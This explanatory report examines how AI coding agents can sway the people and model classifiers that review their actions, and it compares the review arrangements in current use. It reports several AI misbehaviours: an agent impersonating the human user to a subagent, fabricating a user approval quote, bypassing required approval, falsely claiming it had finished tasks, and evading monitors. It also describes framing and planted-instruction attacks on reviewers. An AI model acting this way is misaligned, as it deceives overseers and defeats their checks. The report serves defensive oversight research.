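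Using several models doesn't remove these biases if the models all make the same mistakes. Largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of typed decision models and the 2026 judges (a correlation of 0.95). Two model reviewers may therefore catch much less than two independent reviewers would.

### Leniency towards its own work

The easiest way to add a review is to ask the agent, in the same conversation, whether what it just did is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models from 2024 and 2025, all now outdated. A model wrote a patch or took an action and then rated it, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the user presented the identical work.

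Models often rated their work as safer and more correct when they reviewed it in the conversation where they had produced it than when they reviewed it in a new one. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. In a test of correctness, a model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated each patch in a single reply. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings for broken patches. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably help.

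Telling a model that it had written the patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias came mainly from the patch appearing earlier in the conversation as the model's own output. Opening a new conversation for the review would therefore largely fix the problem, but removing the agent's name from the pull request would not. Nobody has shown that the newest models have the same bias, but opening a new conversation is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

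The bias is also easy to miss in testing, because it was much weaker and often absent when the models rated work by other models or by people. A company could test its reviewer model on a fixed collection of other people's code, get excellent results, and then deploy it to judge the model's own code.

A model may also be lenient towards work by its own family, even in a new conversation. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so simple comparisons can mistake a real difference in quality for bias. Data from GitHub don't show obvious leniency. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examined 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had written and AI products had reviewed. In about 208,000 of them, the same product was both author and reviewer. Three of the four products that the study could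 compare left 58–65% more comments on their own pull requests than on those from other products.

This is weak evidence against leniency. A few pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the difference, and a product's own pull requests may differ from the others it reviews. As with human reviewers, many comments are also poor evidence of a careful check.

### What Anthropic's classifier reads

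If presentation can sway a reviewing model, one remedy is to show that model less. In March 2026, Anthropic described doing this with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages, the descriptions attached to its commands or the tools' results.

Anthropic removes the messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An agent might write, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file certainly belonged to it. Tool results are a risk because they can contain web pages and files written by strangers, some of which include instructions meant to hijack an AI system. The classifier can often judge an action without tool results. If an agent tries to send passwords to an unknown website, for example,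 the classifier can judge that without seeing the page that prompted it.

When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision through framing. A better model might cope with the full record if length was the problem, but it might still be swayed if framing was the problem. Anthropic gave no figures for this comparison, and its description doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the tool results.

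Another version read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because their requests were not in its input. The user's messages are therefore worth including, even though they make some misses more likely.

Withholding tool results also removes useful evidence. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and cancels one called abc123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in the list or made it up. In a similar example from Anthropic's current documentation, the agent runs a command to check whether a code repository is public. The classifier sees the command but not its output, so the user may have to supply that information.

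### Misses, false alarms and consent

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage, which reasons about the same material before deciding.

| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed among 52 real overreaching actions | Missed among 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
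| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose that ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. Adding the slower stage would then avoid about 810 false alarms but let through about one more dangerous action. That trade is worth making if the missed action deletes a scratch file, but not if it deletes a customer database.

The 17% is also quite uncertain. It is about nine of 52 cases, and with so few, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from Anthropic's own employees, who may use agents differently than its customers do.

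Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the mistakes about consent described earlier. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite history that colleagues share. The classifier detected the danger but still allowed the action. It runs on Sonnet 4.6, the model that an earlier verdict swayed by 28 points in the vulnerability experiment. Reading too much into a user's earlier approval may be a related weakness, though nobody has tested the connection.

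Anthropic's instructions now state that a general request doesn't authorise a specific destructive action. But in March the company reported that it had tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, and that every change it tried did more harm than good.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. File edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier, made up 36.8% of all the actions. Even among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it let through 70.3% of those it should have blocked.

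It also blocked 31.9% of the actions it should have allowed. On these requests, it was about as likely to block an acceptable action as an unacceptable one, so its verdicts carried almost no information. The researchers made the requests ambiguous on purpose and tested the version available in April, so these rates don't apply to everyday use today. Still, the results suggest that clearer requests from users could help more than a better classifier, because no reviewer can reliably infer a limit the user never set.

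### What withholding costs

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model typically receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results as well as the user's messages and the proposed action. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, but rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved, and stopped 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 83% of the company's 52 cases, but the two companies used different models and tests, so the figures don't show which design is better. OpenAI also found in its own testing that its reviewer could sometimes be misled.

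Each item that a company withholds from a reviewer closes a channel and removes evidence. The balance depends on the item.

| Item | How it can sway the reviewer | What the reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's messages | Persuasive or selective explanations | Reasons for unusual actions, and honest warnings |
| Tool results | Instructions planted by outsiders | Proof that a file or job is the right one |
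| The user's messages | Vague remarks that look like consent | What the user asked for |
| Earlier verdicts | Anchoring on a mistake | Real problems that another check found |

Evidence is mixed on whether more context helps AI models review code. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests and found that they reviewed worse when given background about the surrounding code than when shown only the diff. No model found more than 31% of the problems that human reviewers had raised. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that reviewers limited to a diff often miss how a change interacts with the rest of the project, and it lets its code reviewer read the whole repository and run code.

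These results are less contradictory than they look, because the benchmark put prepared background into the prompt whether or not the reviewer needed it, while OpenAI's reviewer could look up what was relevant and test its suspicions. The models in both cases are also several generations old. In the web shop, a reviewer with only the diff would see that the ownership check was gone but not whether another file still performed it. A reviewer that could search the code could find out without asking the agent.

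### Facts the agent didn't write

The trade-off is less severe when the missing evidence can come from somewhere other than the agent. Anthropic later gave its classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work, while still withholding the agent's explanations. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

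Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, show the reviewer what a command does. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records its effects, such as the files it changed and the network connections it attempted. A separate model reads a short report of these effects and decides whether they fit the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the workspace to its earlier state.

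This matters because the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell whether a routine cleanup of old build files will delete just those files or run a script that deletes the source code too.

Of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8–21.2% with six other systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, each with a safe version that used the same command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0% of the safe versions. When the reviewer had to rely on predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but wrongful blocking did not.

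Each system ran each task only once. Software can't undo an email or a payment, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run, and some commands can't finish as a result. Caper also reports only immediate effects, so deleting the ownership check would show up as a small change to one file, with no sign of harm.

For that kind of change, the trial has to test the behaviour that matters. The web shop could have independent software log in as one customer, request another customer's order and give the reviewer the result. If the order appears, it makes no difference how the agent described the change.

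## Which channels current review arrangements leave open

Caper is a research system, and most organisations check their agents in simpler ways. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) is the broadest survey of those ways. It groups the security methods from 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins into five categories.

| Method | What it involves | Production systems (of 21) | Papers |
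|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | Limiting the files, tools and networks an agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Asking a person before the agent takes an action | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification | Writing rules for what the agent may do | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | Marking which data and tools are trustworthy | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | Automatically comparing actions with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

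The paper's counts show as many papers on policy specification as on trust labelling and intent anchoring combined, so they don't support its claim that academics study those two methods most. The researchers found 13 papers about the two methods but no product that used either.

They take this as evidence that companies have learned to rely on people, but it is already out of date. Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, and its classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, which is very close to intent anchoring. In August, auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. The survey also relied on public documents, so it may have missed methods that companies don't disclose.

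Scope configuration avoids all five channels, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement when the agent acts. An agent that can't reach the payment system can't change it, however it words its request. But the web shop's agent has to edit the order page to do its job, so a scope limit can't protect the ownership check. Each click on "always allow" also widens the agent's scope, and the researchers report only two products with a way to narrow it again. A reviewer swayed by one reassuring label may therefore have approved many later actions too.

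### Permission prompts

Products differ in what their prompts show. According to the same survey, ChatGPT Actions and Manus ask by default whether to allow an action and give almost no context. Claude Code shows the command itself, and a few products also explain the risk. The most frequent prompts contain the least information, and the most informative displays, such as diffs and plans, accompany less common kinds of request.

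When an approval prompt shows the command, the agent can't leave it out, and a single command is usually too short to overwhelm the reviewer. The reviewer may still lack important information, because a command's effect often depends on files the prompt doesn't show. If the agent also writes the description of the command, it can use that description to influence the reviewer. The phone experiments suggest that an unverified promise of safety can win approvals.

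Timing is the biggest weakness. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands and did worse later in their sessions. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A better way to reduce interruptions is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. The survey cites an Anthropic figure that this reduced prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are for actions that would leave the sandbox, so people have more reason to read them.

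### Plan approval

The agent writes the whole plan, and at that stage the reviewer has no diff or log to compare it with. The agent can therefore influence the reviewer through the labels it chooses and the details it omits. Agents also often depart from their plans, so even a complete and honest plan may not describe what the agent does next.

Reviewing plans leaves less room for influence through timing, because the request comes once, before anyone has become attached to nearly finished work. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but that doesn't show how often they catch harmful steps. Nobody seems to have put a harmful step into some plans, left it out of others and counted how often people noticed. Most plans are shorter than the changes they lead to, which leaves less room for influence through bulk, though a plan like "cache the order page" is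 short partly because it omits the part that matters.

### Pull-request review

The agent writes a pull request's description, but software computes the diff, so the agent has less room to use labels and omissions to influence reviewers who read the diff. Reviewers are less likely to read a large diff carefully, and those in the file-order experiment found one defect less often when the file containing it came last.

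Automated action review makes human code review more important. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier partly because people can review them through version control. That is reasonable if somebody does review them. But Anthropic reports that at companies that have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused all of the increase, since the most productive developers may have adopted it first. Either way, reviewers have more to read at the only stage where anyone is likely to see the deleted lines.

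Reviewers can usually choose when to read a pull request, which helps a little with interruptions. This choice doesn't help with release deadlines or the slow rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues observed.

### Automated action review

Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's messages or descriptions. This gives the agent little opportunity for flattery and limits labels to file names and text inside commands. OpenAI's reviewer also sees the agent's visible updates, so it is more exposed to both flattery and labels. The catch rate of Anthropic's classifier didn't fall during long sessions, which is good evidence that it limits influence through timing, though earlier approvals can still mislead it.

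This design depends on the user's messages coming from the user, which isn't always true when agents delegate work. When an agent starts a second agent, known as a subagent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes a case from the company's internal use. A subagent had refused to post a code review because no person had asked it to. Fable 5.1 started another subagent and introduced itself as the human user. It also claimed to have written the comments itself, although the user had only written "post". Auto mode blocked the command.

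Anthropic checks tasks when an agent delegates them, while the classifier can still identify the instruction as coming from an agent. It checks again when the subagent returns its results, but this check only adds a warning. Software should record who wrote each message so that reviewers don't have to infer it from the wording.

Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service, even if the user appears to have agreed, so a vague remark can't count as consent. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The agent's most persistent attempts can therefore reach a human reviewer, and people did much worse than the classifier in Anthropic's test. People may pay more attention to a prompt that follows three blocks, but Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate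 for these prompts.

Data from real use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

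### Audits of the log

An auditor whose log the agent can't alter can find actions that the agent's report leaves out. The auditor also has no release to approve and is less likely to be in conversation with the agent, which should weaken any flattery. The main drawback is that the harm may already have happened.

Reviewers can use logs to detect a false approval, as in a case from Anthropic's own monitoring described in the same system card. The software required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 supplied an approval quote that the user had never written. An auditor who read only the approval would have found nothing wrong, but comparing it with the user's messages exposed the problem. Ordinary software could make that comparison before the operation runs.

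Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and concluded that they were trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of their own. The figure includes only the cases that the monitoring caught. Bulk remains an open channel when humans audit logs, because the logs are long and nobody appears to have measured how often auditors miss something. Automated monitoring helps with the volume but may have the same weaknesses as other model reviewers.

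### The arrangements compared

In the table, the first word describes what the design does to a channel, and the word in brackets describes the evidence. "Measured" means researchers have measured the channel's effect in that arrangement, "inferred" means the judgement comes from the design or from studies of other settings, and "unknown" means nobody can yet say how much the channel matters there. "Automated review" means a design like Anthropic's, which withholds the agent's messages.

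| Arrangement | Labels | Omission | Bulk | Flattery and emotion | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Open (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Open (unknown) | Open (measured) |
| Plan approval | Open (inferred) | Open (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Open (unknown) | Narrowed (inferred) |
| Pull-request review | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Open (measured) | Open (unknown) | Open (inferred) |
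| Automated action review | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (measured) |
| Log audit | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Open (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) | Narrowed (inferred) |

Only three of the 25 judgements are based on measurements. Those measurements come from Anthropic's tester experiment and the file-order experiment, both of which have the limits described earlier.

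Automated review has no "open" in its row, but the row covers only the actions it sees, and it doesn't see the web shop's edit. The remaining checks before the merge are a plan that may not mention the ownership check and a pull request where it may be easy to miss. An organisation that wants two real checks on such a change must make sure the change passes through both.

### What current tests measure

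AI companies test their models for manipulation, but mostly in conversation. The DeepMind experiments, which expand on results Google published with Gemini 3, didn't ask participants to check any work the model had done. Akbulut and colleagues also describe six earlier benchmarks, which cover behaviour such as dishonest answers, manipulative design patterns and compliance with requests for unethical persuasion. As described there, none measures whether a reviewer approves a harmful action.

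Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns against simulated people. A version without the usual safety training scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the targets were simulated. The test concerns someone using a model to influence the public, rather than an agent influencing the person who checks its work.

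In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk it had to evaluate before releasing a model, and said it would address the risk through measures such as its terms of service. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who thought this was a mistake. Another researcher, unnamed in the article, found it reasonable and pointed out that manipulation is hard to evaluate before release. That is a fair point about propaganda, where the harm depends on how people use the model. But terms of service only restrict customers, so they don't protect a developer who follows every rule and receives a misleading description from the agent.

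Other parts of system cards come closer to action review. OpenAI measures whether its models leave known obstacles out of their reports. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass required human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 also falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. When it reviewed records of other sessions, it was slightly more lenient if told that Claude had produced them. Hiding the author's name may therefore help a little with this model, though Khullar and colleagues found that using a new conversation mattered much more.

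The closest tests give a model a hidden side task and check whether a monitor notices. In some of them, Mythos 5.1 evaded detection more successfully than every other model Anthropic tested. These tests measure the right outcome, but a single evasion rate doesn't show whether the model succeeded through a bland label, a missing fact or sheer volume. The people who design reviews therefore learn little about what to fix.

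Good results can also be misleading if the model knows it is being tested. The AI news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra that it considered low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that not observing failures doesn't show that the model is reliable across settings. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated tests have limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, which are the conditions in which people find agents hardest to review.

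### Planted test cases

An organisation can measure its own reviewers without waiting for better model tests. It could use Anthropic's experiment with paid testers as a simple template and plant harmful actions in plans, pull requests and logs. Its software would have to stop those actions from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them.

Planted cases are more informative if their presentation varies. Half the reviewers might see a harmful change with a plain description, and the other half the same change with a reassuring one. Harmless changes should get both descriptions too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. To learn where a review failed, the company can have the software record whether the reviewer opened the relevant file, ask a short question afterwards about whether they noticed the problem, and check whether they objected in their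 decision.

This takes a fair amount of data. Suppose a reassuring description raises the miss rate from 30% to 45%. A company would need about 160 cases with each description, or 320 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty reviewers who each saw one case a week would take 16 weeks. At half an hour per case, that is 160 hours of work. A small company can't spare that much time, but it could share results with others, or settle for a rough overall miss rate from a few dozen cases.

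Someone other than the people who tune the review system should write some of the test cases. Apollo Research did this for Anthropic's classifier, keeping one set of simulated attacks that Anthropic never saw. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is much better evidence of improvement than a retest on examples Anthropic had already seen.

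Bodkin and colleagues describe oversight red-teaming, a related proposal by Chan and colleagues in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its oversight catches the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal emphasises automated oversight and doesn't test whether the people involved understand the work. Planted cases can test people too, but reviewers should know that tests happen, even if they don't know when. Otherwise, they could stop trusting the organisation when they first discover one.

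### Logs and accountability

Independent logs help with several channels. Reviewers can use them to check labels, find omitted actions and see whether a request came too late. Logs help little with bulk unless software picks out what matters and shows it where the reviewer is already looking. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of their interface with 12 people, participants used the labels attached to individual messages but largely ignored a side panel listing every tactic found so far. The volume of information overwhelmed them. A warning next to the deleted ownership check is therefore likely to be more useful than a complete dashboard on another page.

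Accountability might make reviewers more willing to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The finding concerns how accountable people feel, so naming someone as accountable in a policy document may not be enough.

It can also be unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for a system they can't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. A developer who receives dozens of prompts a day didn't choose that number. If they approve one that lets a customer database leak, the managers who set the workload should have to explain it too. Reviewers who fear punishment also have a reason to hide problems they missed,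 which keeps the company from learning from them.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test understanding directly. Independent experts choose a piece of AI research or development and question the people responsible for it in a meeting like a thesis defence. The people being questioned may use AI tools to find and display the work, but not to answer questions. Together, they have to explain the work's design, how the software behaves and why they made the important decisions. They don't have to explain everything that happens inside a neural network, since nobody can.

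The auditors give short notice so that people can't learn the material just for the meeting. They give each team a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. If a team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Teams can appeal, and a poor result shouldn't affect anyone's performance review.

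The audits rely on sampling. If a share *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than at finding a single developer who merged a change without reading it.

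No company has tried auditing whether its staff understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training and system access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. An AI company could easily spare this much time for an important training run, but a web shop couldn't for a faster order page. The pilot's designers acknowledge that if auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to reveal that they didn't.

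An audit of this kind could counter every channel indirectly, because someone who expects to explain a change has a reason to look beyond the agent's account of it. It could still miss omissions, since a developer who learned about a system from the agent's explanations may describe it fluently but leave out whatever the agent did. The auditors have to know enough to ask about the missing part. The proposal lets them use AI to prepare, so they would also need to read at least some of the code themselves.

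Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for leading AI companies and recognise other risks, including competitive pressure to weaken the standard and auditors who depend on the company for income. A much simpler version might still help elsewhere. Before merging any change to access control, the developer could explain to a colleague, without using the agent's summary, who will be able to see what. Nobody has tested this either, but it takes five minutes and addresses the question that matters for the order page.

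### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The category would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants but not a coding agent at a web shop. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

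The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Awareness offers only modest protection, since complexity and insincere praise both influenced people who understood what was going on. A provider that showed a warning about automation bias but let the agent write every description would address awareness and still leave most of the channels open.

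Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't say how much of a reviewer's information has to come from outside the system. Bodkin and colleagues note that it is also vague about how much overseers have to understand. Article 5 bans manipulative AI, but only when the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it is unlikely to cover an agent that gives a risky change a bland title.

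According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment to the Act postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Until then, providers have time to run planted cases and measure how often the people who oversee their systems catch a harmful action.
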